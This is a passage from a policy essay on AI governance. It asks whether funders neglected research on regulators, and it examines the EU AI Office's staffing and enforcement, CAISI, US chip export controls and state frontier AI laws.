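Muehlhauser remarked in 2020 that relatively few people working on AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI. He found this understandable because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most people's planning horizons, and might be impossible to work on until later. *Components of strategic clarity*, an overview of research on long-term AI governance, similarly describes a small group of active researchers at a handful of institutions and some lines of research that nobody had pursued.

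Academic careers probably made this worse. Scholars of public administration need cases and records to publish, and an agency that doesn't exist yet has neither, so another paper on drug approval would be safer. This is an inference, and confirming it would require the applications that funders received, sorted by subject. It is also only a partial explanation, because funding affects how many researchers there are. Open Philanthropy helped a summer programme with five fellows become a large source of technical safety researchers. If few specialists in regulation applied in 2024, one reason may be that hardly anyone had paid to train them in 2019.

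Those who did apply had to make a case that was hard to judge. Environmental funders can measure wildlife, water quality or carbon emissions. Campos and Schiff point out that funders trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe have no such measure, so they rely on indirect signs and their own strategic views. In its 2024 call, Open Philanthropy first screened applicants mainly on whether they had a plausible strategy for reducing the risk of global catastrophe, a record of success, and strategic judgement. It suggested spending no more than an hour on the form. A study of how inspectors decide which companies to visit is many steps removed from preventing a catastrophe, and an hour is not much time to explain those steps to a reader from another field.

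That difficulty alone can't explain the gap, because forecasts of AI progress are just as hard to connect to a prevented catastrophe, and funders paid for many of them. Funders may have preferred forecasts and tests because they produce something a grantmaker can look at, such as a chart of computing power or a score. Campos and Schiff add that funders who put little into an area early on may never learn whether it is promising. A neglected area can then stay neglected without anyone deciding against it.

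Project size may have mattered too. The 2024 call advised that projects costing less than $200,000 a year should ideally seek money from other funders, though it still welcomed applicants whom those funders had rejected. A project by one law professor with a research assistant could easily cost less than that.

Donors' limits on what they would fund explain less of the gap. Open Philanthropy could pass applications to more than twenty other philanthropists, but each gave far less than Open Philanthropy did and typically wanted only a narrow subset of what it recommended. A project that didn't suit Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, therefore had few alternatives. This matters a great deal for lobbying groups, but a study of how to set fines is among the least controversial work in AI policy, and it is hard to see why a donor who paid for think tanks would object to it.

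### The gap before 2023

If urgency caused the neglect of regulator research, that research should have been more common before the urgency began. Open Philanthropy's 37 early governance grants, all made before ChatGPT's release, allow a rough check. Only the 2017 grant to UCLA looks at all likely to have paid for such research. Open Philanthropy expressed little urgency at the time and no legislature was close to creating an AI agency, so neither short timelines nor a policy window can explain those choices.

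The gap predates the urgency, so something else must have started it. Sign uncertainty is the best candidate, because Muehlhauser gave it as his reason at the time. The test can't show whether urgency kept the gap open later. In 2018 it was reasonable to neglect the staffing of an agency that might never exist, but by 2024 several governments had AI institutes, so the same neglect needed a new explanation. Testing possible explanations would require a list of governance grants from 2021 onwards, classified in the same way, with purposes as well as recipients.

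Some recent grants show that urgency can have the opposite effect. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Founders Pledge directed about $1.16 million to five projects in that period. The EU's AI Office was due to gain power over frontier models on 2 August, and Founders Pledge wanted to help before then. It gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people, which the office needed to enforce the AI Act. Another $63,000 went to a group that makes test results from different laboratories comparable. The deadline therefore led Founders Pledge to put about two-thirds of the money towards regulators' technical capacity.

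The other two grants fit the critics' account better. A British think tank received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI institute during what Founders Pledge called a "narrow window", and a Berlin group received about $300,000 to coordinate some 130 organisations. None of the five grants paid for a study of how the AI Office should investigate a company or choose a penalty. The sums are also tiny compared with Coefficient's. Still, a fixed enforcement date seems to have drawn a donor's attention to a regulator's needs when a general belief in short timelines had not.

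### Funders in less of a hurry

A comparison with other funders would help separate the remaining explanations. The Ford, MacArthur and Hewlett foundations, the Nuffield Foundation in Britain and government research councils did not build their AI programmes around short timelines. If these bodies funded many studies of AI regulators while AI safety funders paid for few, then the scholars existed and the AI safety funders' own priorities explain the gap. If the councils also funded few, a shortage of willing scholars becomes the likelier cause, because councils mostly choose among projects that academics propose.

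The evidence for this test is thin. The Stanford study of whether agencies obeyed their AI mandates shows no sign of AI safety money, so at least one university could support such work by other means. Urgency also may not be peculiar to AI safety funders. Anamitra Deb, who runs the responsible technology programme at Omidyar Network, a funder with broader concerns, co-wrote *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. But this is only one paper, and a count of grants would be better evidence.

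The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations responded to an older emergency, the Soviet warheads, by funding a research task force. Its lead author, Ash Carter, briefed the senators, then stayed behind to help three of their aides draft the law. He did research, advocacy and drafting within weeks, so they didn't compete for his time. But Muehlhauser chose this case because it was a famous success, which makes it a poor guide to how often this happens.

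Even if a full comparison showed that AI safety funders neglected research on regulators while Ford and research councils did not, urgency might not be the reason. AI safety funders also differ in their doubts about regulation and their focus on catastrophe. It would be better to compare AI safety funders that have different timelines, or one funder's grants before and after its staff changed their minds about timelines. Coefficient Giving's leaders began to take short timelines more seriously around 2025, so its grants over the following few years may eventually allow the second comparison.

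### Where the scholars went

If urgency used up people's time, we would expect some scholars of regulation to have left research for policy jobs, or at least put their studies aside. But there are signs that some scholars moved into research on AI regulators, including Carpenter, who studied the FDA before turning to AI. Others, including Anderljung and Cuéllar, wrote both policy proposals and research, though they might have done more research if they hadn't written the proposals.

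These people are a poor sample because they are known for research they finished. The sample would miss anyone who gave up a half-written study of enforcement to join a government institute. The field may also lose people before they become scholars. Berger and Oehlsen describe fellowships that help people early in their careers move into jobs in nonprofits, government offices and AI companies. If a law graduate takes a fellowship instead of starting a doctorate, no department loses anyone, but there may be one fewer specialist in AI enforcement six years later.

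Some of that would be a gain, because someone who has spent two years inside an agency knows things about it that an outsider would struggle to find out, and could write them down. A researcher could check whether former fellows do this by following everyone who published on AI agencies before 2023, along with the early fellows, and asking each what they would otherwise have been working on.

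## What limited AI regulators once they were set up

If thin research harmed AI regulators, as premise 5 claims, the harm should be visible in the bodies that governments have set up or given new work since 2022. Most of these bodies have struggled with something, but where the cause was a lack of money, legal power or political support, another study would have changed little. Even where officials lacked knowledge, the research may have existed and legislators may have ignored a timely warning.

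The European Union provides the most evidence, because its AI Act came with an office that has a budget and can fine the largest AI companies.

### Seventy-one people in Brussels

The AI Office sits inside the European Commission, the EU's executive. It opened in 2024 and enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on implementing the Act. In September 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total above 125 and reported plans to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The office seems to have missed that target, because *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) still gives 125 for late 2025, against a goal of 140. The Commission may have aimed higher. In *Answer for question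 E-001868/25*, its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen (2025), gave Parliament a target of 202 full-time posts by December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the goal of 140.

In 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Virkkunen replied that the EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) counted 71 in the two units that enforce the rules, one for checking compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced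 models. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts to these two units during 2027.

Whether 71 is too few depends on the work, and estimates of what the office needs vary. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for model developers wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the whole Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Neither Christoph nor Gardhouse and colleagues explain the basis for these numbers. A study of how many weeks of expert time it takes to evaluate one model would have been useful research on regulators, and it might have strengthened the case for more staff.

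The office also pays too little to compete for the people it wants. Gardhouse and colleagues compared yearly base pay for senior technical jobs:

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some jobs above $724,000 |

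The company figures are rough because they come from websites where employees report their own pay. EU staff pay very little tax, as Transformer notes, which somewhat narrows the gap with the British institute but still leaves a large gap with the companies.

Transformer found other obstacles. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. In September 2025 the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. (By the end of July 2026 it had an adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate.) At least two of its staff had left for the British institute, which had about 250 people at the time. The institute hires people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs, and it began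 with £100 million, compared with the AI Office's €46.5 million. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, says the British government deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

The obstacles were money and the Commission's personnel rules. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the Act requires member states to give their national authorities adequate staff and funds but makes no such requirement for the AI Office, and warned that the office would be competing for experts with some of the richest companies in the world. The article came out in September 2024, seven weeks after the Act entered into force, which was too late to add the requirement.

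An earlier article probably wouldn't have helped much. Novelli and colleagues preferred to keep some tasks inside the Commission and give others to one or more agencies with some independence from it. But the EU's agencies mostly hire under the same staff regulations and pay grades as the Commission, so a separate agency would have had the same problem. Anyone could also have found the pay gap by looking up both salaries.

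### Four months of enforcement

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office received information from developers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them, but it couldn't compel them to cooperate. Mythos arrived in April 2026, during this period. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and Virkkunen could tell the Parliament only that access would become mandatory in August where the Commission needed it. Until then, the EU depended on the company's goodwill for almost four months.

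Regulators were held back by limits on their legal power, which legislators had chosen. Legislators gave developers a year to adapt before anyone could fine them, as is normal with a new law. They could have learned from a study of enforcement that a year covers several generations of models, but they could already see how quickly models were changing.

Since August the Commission has had three powers, which Christoph describes as steps on a ladder. It can demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may include source code. Finally, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

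The office took the first step within the month, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The office sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

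In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. The Commission does not seem to have compelled an evaluation, restricted a model or fined anyone by early December.

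Four months of questions is about typical, judging by Christoph's comparison with the EU's Digital Services Act, and is slow only by the standard of people who expect the worst from the next model. The Act began to apply to very large online platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none led to a fine in the first year, even though the Digital Services Act team had more people, some with years of experience in competition cases.

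### Checking what developers claim

An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 asked the Commission to follow its questions with the remaining enforcement steps. More interestingly, it asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as how much computing power they used or how their models did on tests, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations. The organisations behind the letter want stricter enforcement, so they have a reason to stress this gap, but their description of the system is correct.

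Once a developer has told the Commission that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, it must submit a framework for managing those risks and, by the time of release, a report on that model. Under the code of practice, the developer chooses evaluations that are "appropriate" or in line with the state of the art, and justifies the choice. Gardhouse and colleagues think this flexibility may help the rules keep up with the technology but complicates enforcement, since two companies can read the same commitment differently. An official who disagrees with a company's choice needs to know the tests about as well as the company does.

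The official may also need to run the tests again, which takes a lot of computing power. The Act gives no clear guidance on how the AI Office should get it. Renting it from a commercial cloud may be a security problem when the model is powerful and the test data are sensitive. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

Lack of money explains some of this. But if a developer under-reports its training run, the office has no dependable way to find out, however many people it hires. The 2024 paper *Position* pointed out this gap in the Act two months before the Act entered into force. Novelli and colleagues added that the threshold itself was going out of date as smaller models improved. Ball (2025) similarly argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which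 were plainly among the most capable but get much of their ability from further training after the main run.

Research on how to verify training runs was missing, and more of it would plausibly have changed the Act's design. If engineers had had a working method by 2023, legislators could have written it into the Act as a condition for large data centres. A clear demonstration that no such method existed might instead have persuaded them to rely less on self-declaration. *Position* showed this, but only after the text was final.

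### Who is responsible for an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues also studied how the Act divides enforcement, using AI agents as the hard case. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which already check products such as toys and machinery, supervise most systems that other companies build on those models. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both.

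Suppose a French firm sells an agent that screens job applicants and runs on an American company's model. A French authority checks the agent, and the AI Office checks the model. If the agent starts to reject qualified people, the fault might lie in the model, the software the firm wrote around it, or the employer's settings. The Act requires companies to report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system or model, but the model's developer, the firm and the employer could each truthfully say that they can't. The firm is also supposed to design the agent so that a person can oversee it, yet it depends on the model's developer for much of the information needed to do that.

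The rules also leave gaps after an incident. National authorities must act when a high-risk system causes serious harm, but the Commission can choose whether to act when the cause is a general-purpose model, and under the code of practice the developer proposes what the regulator should do. The European AI Board, on which each member state has a seat, can't settle disputes between national authorities. Novelli and colleagues point out that the corresponding board for data protection can, and that this power proved critical in handling contentious Irish rulings on big technology companies.

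This paper is a clear example of research on regulators that AI safety funders helped pay for. The acknowledgements list the Israel Science Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. Two of its three authors work at The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the open letter, so they aren't neutral about whether the AI Office needs more resources. The paper came out two years after the Act entered into force.

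An earlier version could hardly have covered agents, which companies began to deploy widely only after legislators had settled the text. It could have covered who supervises a system that one company builds on another company's model, because that problem was visible as soon as ChatGPT had customers. However, Gardhouse and colleagues give no case in which an authority has lost an investigation because responsibility was divided this way, so the harm is still a prediction, though a good one.

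Christoph also gives an example of a lesson that legislators did learn. Europe's data protection law left enforcement to 27 national authorities, some of them short of staff, and enforcement was slow and uneven as a result. Under the AI Act, the Commission fines the developers of general-purpose models directly. So studying an older regulator, or just remembering what had gone wrong with it, could change the design, though it didn't always, as with the AI Board.

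### Sixteen late governments

The Act required every member state to name its national authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing or had not put their choice into law. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

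By November 2026, more than a year after the deadline, sixteen governments had missed it. Six of them (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had not chosen an authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. These numbers come from Politico, as cited in 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian report. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has asked the European Commission to begin formal proceedings against the late states. The Commission had said before the deadline that it might do so.

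On 2 December 2026, the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent came into force, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). In a country that has not yet chosen an authority, victims have no national office to complain to, though the Commission says they can also go to court. The guidelines on how the ban applies were still a draft, open for comment until January 2027.

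Governments had plenty of advice about which authority to choose. When a country can't decide between its ministries, the reason isn't usually a lack of research on the options. For Germany, Novelli and colleagues had compared a new agency, an existing agency, and a centre of AI experts inside an existing agency. They recommended the centre, perhaps in the banking regulator, which has long experience of supervising machine learning, and warned that a new agency would take a long time to set up. Germany's draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body.

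In ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*, Estonia's justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, partly blamed the EU for her country's delay. She said the EU had amended its package of AI laws in the meantime. On agency design, she would prefer one central European authority, and small countries may well be right that 27 sets of AI inspectors is too many. But governments that disliked the arrangement had four years to object after the Commission published its draft in 2021. The main obstacle here seems to be a lack of political will. Lawrence and colleagues found in 2022 that American agencies behaved much the same when the White House asked for their AI plans.

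### Late standards and postponed duties

The Act's strictest rules for AI systems cover high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and they depend on technical standards for their detail. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write those standards. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues, writing that summer, expected the standards only in the last quarter of the year. Companies would therefore have had to comply before the standards were available.

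An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The law's recitals attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, which gives the standards bodies a deadline, but the standards could be late again.

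The delay is partly institutional. Most of the people on the European committee that writes the standards come from industry, while universities and civil society often lack the time or money to take part, or don't know that they can. But the subject is also hard. The planned standard on accuracy lists ways to measure it but doesn't say how accurate a system must be before a company may sell it. Setting a minimum would require knowing how much error is tolerable in, say, a system that ranks job applicants, and how to test for it so that two laboratories get the same result.

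Companies also can't always tell whether the strict rules apply to them. In March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating, the German initiative appliedAI had experts sort 106 real uses of AI into the draft Act's categories. The experts couldn't place almost 40 percent with confidence. This is one of the best pieces of regulator research from that time because it was cheap and quick and found a fault in the law before it passed. But it didn't prevent the problem, and Gardhouse and colleagues still can't say whether an agent that trains a company's employees counts as education, which the Act treats as high-risk.

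So research had identified this problem too, at least in part. I would still attribute the case to missing knowledge, because nobody knew how to write the standards, and because a few studies like appliedAI's, spread over 2021 and 2022, would have shown legislators that their dates were unrealistic. Such studies might also have led to clearer categories.

### A testing centre without a statute

The American case has more to do with legal authority than with knowledge. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology in November 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI. The institute had no basis in statute and could not require a company to hand over a model. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements signed in August 2024.

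President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its new brief kept voluntary testing but gave more weight to competition, the risks of foreign models, and protecting American companies from foreign regulation. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, less than an eighth of what Watney thinks CAISI needs each year.

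CAISI was limited by its lack of legal power and by a lack of political will to grant it. Because it had no statute, it couldn't compel anyone or keep its original mission when the government changed. No study was needed to show that a president can undo an earlier president's order. Congress could have passed the Center for AI Policy's model law or Senator Romney's proposal for a new office, but it passed neither. Even after Mythos, the White House chose another voluntary programme.

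### The bureau that polices chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, enforces the limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which the United States introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later. It has most of what CAISI lacks, including wide powers under a 2018 statute, criminal penalties that include prison, and its own investigators.

The bureau still can't keep track of the chips. A company in Malaysia or Singapore can buy them legally and ship them on to China, and at one point the bureau had a single officer to check exported goods across all of Southeast Asia. The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced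 that it had broken up one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

The bureau's budget to cover every kind of controlled export was about $191 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and about $235 million for 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies warned as early as late 2022 that the bureau's budget and data systems were inadequate. The Center for a New American Security recommended a register of chips and more money for the bureau in an October 2023 paper on chip smuggling. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the Center for a New American Security, so AI safety money had probably helped support a group that worked on the right question.

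The bureau mostly lacked money, and later the government's aims shifted as well. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, where smugglers had already been taking it. The bureau also lacked some knowledge, such as the cost of chips that report their own location, one of Green-Lowe's examples. But with one officer in the region, it had cheaper improvements to make first.

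Ball argues that traditional regulation is unlikely to adapt quickly enough to AI, and that a central regulator is a poor choice for practical and political reasons. He argues that alternatives such as compute governance, which means controlling AI through its chips, also fall short during the transition to advanced AI. He proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

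Export controls give his doubts some support, since even an agency with strong powers and a clear target has let a great many chips through. But controlling chips is harder than supervising developers, because there are millions of chips and they change hands, while only a few companies build frontier models. That is why Ball thinks the law can monitor those companies "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity". The EU's experience so far suggests that this claim is too hopeful. Its AI Office has only a few dozen companies to supervise under its rules for models, and it still depends on what they choose to tell it. Private certifiers would need the same technical knowledge, and the government would need enough of it to tell good certifiers from bad ones.

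### State laws with short records

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, who must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The revenue test partly matches Ball's advice to regulate companies instead of models. But the state has little means of its own to judge the frameworks, because neither the emergency office, which mostly deals with fires and earthquakes, nor the attorney general tests models as part of its regular work.

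New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, instead puts an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Novelli and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement for Germany. An existing regulator already knows how to examine a company and charge it for the cost. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has had nothing to enforce yet.

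California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with outside audits, and Illinois's SB 315 deals with frontier AI. All three are too new to show whether missing research has harmed them. The California measures deserve the most attention because the auditing methods that Guha and colleagues described are weak, and a state can keep a list of auditors without knowing what a good audit is. State AI laws also face political opposition. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

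### How many cases research would have changed

The table groups the cases by their main obstacle. The last column gives a judgement, which nobody can check, about what legislators would plausibly have done with better research.

| Main obstacle | Case | What the regulator could not do | Had research named it? | Would better research have changed the design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | AI Office since August 2026 | Verify what developers report | Yes, as the Act became final | Plausibly |
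| Missing knowledge | EU rules for high-risk systems | Start on time with usable standards | Partly, in 2023 | Plausibly |
| Money | AI Office staffing | Hire enough experts | Yes, just after the Act | Probably not |
| Money | Bureau of Industry and Security | Stop chip smuggling | Yes, from 2022 | Probably not |
| Legal power | AI Office before August 2026 | Compel access to Mythos | No sign of it | Probably not |
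| Legal power and political will | US AI Safety Institute and CAISI | Require tests or keep its mission | Others had drafted laws to fix it | Probably not |
| Political will | EU national authorities | Exist by the deadline | Partly, in 2024 | Probably not |
| Too early to tell | State laws | Little record yet | Partly, for audits | Unknown |

Better research would plausibly have changed the design in two of the seven cases that have a record. Both depended on technical questions, how to verify a training run and how to measure whether a system is good enough, that an expert in administrative law couldn't have answered working alone. The count could rise to three if a careful estimate of the AI Office's workload would have gotten it more staff before the Act passed, or fall to one if the standards were late mainly because committees are slow.

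## Whether the research could have waited

Someone could accept that better research would have improved some AI regulators and still think that funders spent their money in the right order. They could argue that a law has to pass while legislators are interested, and that the agency's problems will be easier to study once it exists.

### A rough law and an office to update it

In May 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that even a bill with passionate support from both parties would take Congress at least six to nine months to pass. The agency would then need several months to hire staff and several more to write rules, and companies would get a few months to adapt, so the rules might take effect around October 2027. No bill had that much support, and he thought advocates might need three years to build a movement first, which would delay the first effect on companies until around 2030.

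He accepts that parts of a law passed now could go out of date, but argues that it would protect the public in the meantime. He doesn't think waiting would produce a more durable law, because he expects AI to change even faster later. He estimates that his organisation's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. He compares this with a 0.1 percent chance of saving a billion people, which is worth $1 trillion at $1 million a life.

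This is a good argument for passing a rough law rather than none, provided the law works, and an equally good argument for finding out how to make it work. If a study raised the 0.1 percent to 0.11 percent, it would be worth $100 billion on the same assumptions, far more than any study of inspections costs. Green-Lowe's calendar also leaves time for such a study. If it began in May 2025 and took three years, it would finish in 2028, about when his movement would be ready to push its bill.

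His organisation, the Center for AI Policy, published a model bill in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The bill seriously addresses the problem of obsolescence. It would create an Office of Standards to follow changes in AI and update the bill's technical thresholds. The head of the new agency could change those thresholds by regulation without going back to Congress. Citizens could ask the agency to act on a new kind of threat, and it would have to respond. Mowshowitz reports that, under the 2024 version, the agency would have to review the thresholds for its "high-concern" systems by 1 September every year and could pay many of its staff 150 percent of normal base pay.

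These provisions would probably keep a number up to date, but they do less for the rest of the agency's work, most of which the bill leaves the agency to work out. Mowshowitz found that the bill lists considerations for granting a permit but leaves the actual criteria almost entirely open. The agency would have 12 months after passage to define the most dangerous class of systems and 30 months to decide on what terms a company could release one. So the bill's drafters put off the research and gave it a deadline that would fall while the agency was still hiring. Jules Robins, the only other person who took up Mowshowitz's request to read the bill, was enthusiastic but thought much of it would need "lots of further research and rule-making" to become effective.

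Mowshowitz also doubted that a government agency, even a new one, would correct itself in practice. He noticed that the yearly review covers only whether the thresholds are adequate, and thought it should also cover whether they are still necessary. Someone with experience of government told him that an existing agency would handle administration and enforcement better than a new one. He considered that an open question. The Office of Standards could not settle it later, because the office would be part of the agency whose existence was in doubt.

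### Filtering ideas before working them out

The reader who defended having many more ideas than drafts also suspected that a few policies account for most of the possible benefit. If so, a field should discard most ideas before anyone spends a year on one. In what they called "hot takes" on Green-Lowe's list of eleven undrafted policies, the reader judged four to be clearly good, though one of those was not urgent. They couldn't tell whether three others (visas, compulsory insurance and limits on autonomous weapons) would be good or bad.

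This advice makes sense for details that belong to a single scheme. In 2021 nobody knew whether any legislature would require licences for AI models, and a long study of how to revoke one might have been wasted. But many of a regulator's problems come up under almost any scheme. Registers, licences and limits on computing power all require officials to check what developers tell them, and to hire people who can do the checking. A funder could have paid for work on these problems without guessing which policy would be adopted.

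Research on regulators is also one of the better ways to filter policy ideas. When appliedAI's experts tried to sort real uses of AI into the EU's draft categories, they were testing an idea before it became law. The reader's own list could use such a test. It counts monitoring of computing power among the clearly good ideas, but answers to the open questions about inspectors and costs might change that.

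### Learning on the job

A third defence of waiting is that an agency learns its work mainly by doing it. Schuett and colleagues come close to this when they advise starting with principles and adding rules later. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, for leaving today's technical standards out of the statute, because those standards would soon be wrong. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* makes a similar point about American states, whose frontier AI laws could inform a federal one.

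There is a lot of truth in this. When the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, its staff began to find out how developers respond to a regulator that can fine them, and nobody could have studied that in 2022. But an agency can learn only from what it can see and understand. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) made this point in comments on a draft report for California. It considers regular updates to the definition of a covered model a critical design choice, and says that a law should name a capable body to make them and give that body the information and expertise it needs. The more a law leaves to an agency, the more the agency's powers and staff matter, and somebody has to design those before the agency opens.

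Learning also doesn't help if the agency can't act on it. Mark and Scher warn that American rulemaking is too slow to keep up with improvements in AI's efficiency, and that creating the agency could itself take years. Besides taking public comments, an agency normally has to send a significant rule to the White House budget office for review, and it must be able to justify the rule in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the car safety regulator for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without an adequate explanation. Changes to an agency's internal organisation, personnel and procedures require far fewer procedural steps. So officials could reorganise their inspection teams in a few weeks, but changing what developers must report might take a year or two.

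*Certified Safe* sorts its recommendations partly by timing. Three are urgent for anyone who wants approval regulation within a few years. Four more can come later, but a regulator should seriously pursue them before applying the scheme to frontier models. Sorting the research this way is better than giving one answer on whether all of it could have waited.

### What a statute fixes

An agency cannot make some choices about its own design. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores AI laws, and its criteria list several of these choices. A law scores highest if it guarantees the oversight body's independence and gives it power to write rules, investigate and enforce. To earn that score, it must also provide dedicated money, require particular kinds of expertise, and set up permanent coordination with other agencies. An agency that opens without these has to ask the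 legislature for them, usually over the objections of the companies it oversees.

American courts have made a law's original wording matter more. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge may reject the interpretation an agency uses to fix a vague law. The Supreme Court has also limited agencies' power to try complaints before in-house judges, according to Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials*.

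The source of an agency's money is especially hard to change, because whoever pays gets used to the influence. A 2026 federal draft bill would rely partly on independent bodies to verify developers' claims. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), published later that year, covers how much access such bodies need, how to protect trade secrets, how to separate those who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out, and even how to collect and distribute the money. If Congress takes up the bill, it can use this study in writing the statute. If Congress had passed the bill at once, verifiers might already have had paying customers with an interest in keeping things as they were.

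### Repairs that came late or never

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, shows how long a founding choice can last. In 1914 Congress gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms, whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he had the power to fire them (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor*, 2026).

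Both sides can use this case. The design lasted more than a century, so it mattered that Congress had thought about it in 1914. But a scholar who spent 2021 to 2024 designing an independent AI commission on the FTC's model would have seen its central feature become unconstitutional two years later. A careful scholar might have anticipated this, since in 2020 the Court had allowed the president to dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

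The FTC also repaired a weakness by itself when it created an Office of Technology in 2023 and began to build a staff of technologists. Technical staff seem to be the easiest thing to add to an old agency, if it has the money and its leaders want them.

Congress once had technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. Two senators, one from each party, introduced a bill to revive it in 2023, but it is still closed. The office was an advisory body, not a regulator, but a regulator that depends on Congress for its yearly budget could also lose its funding.

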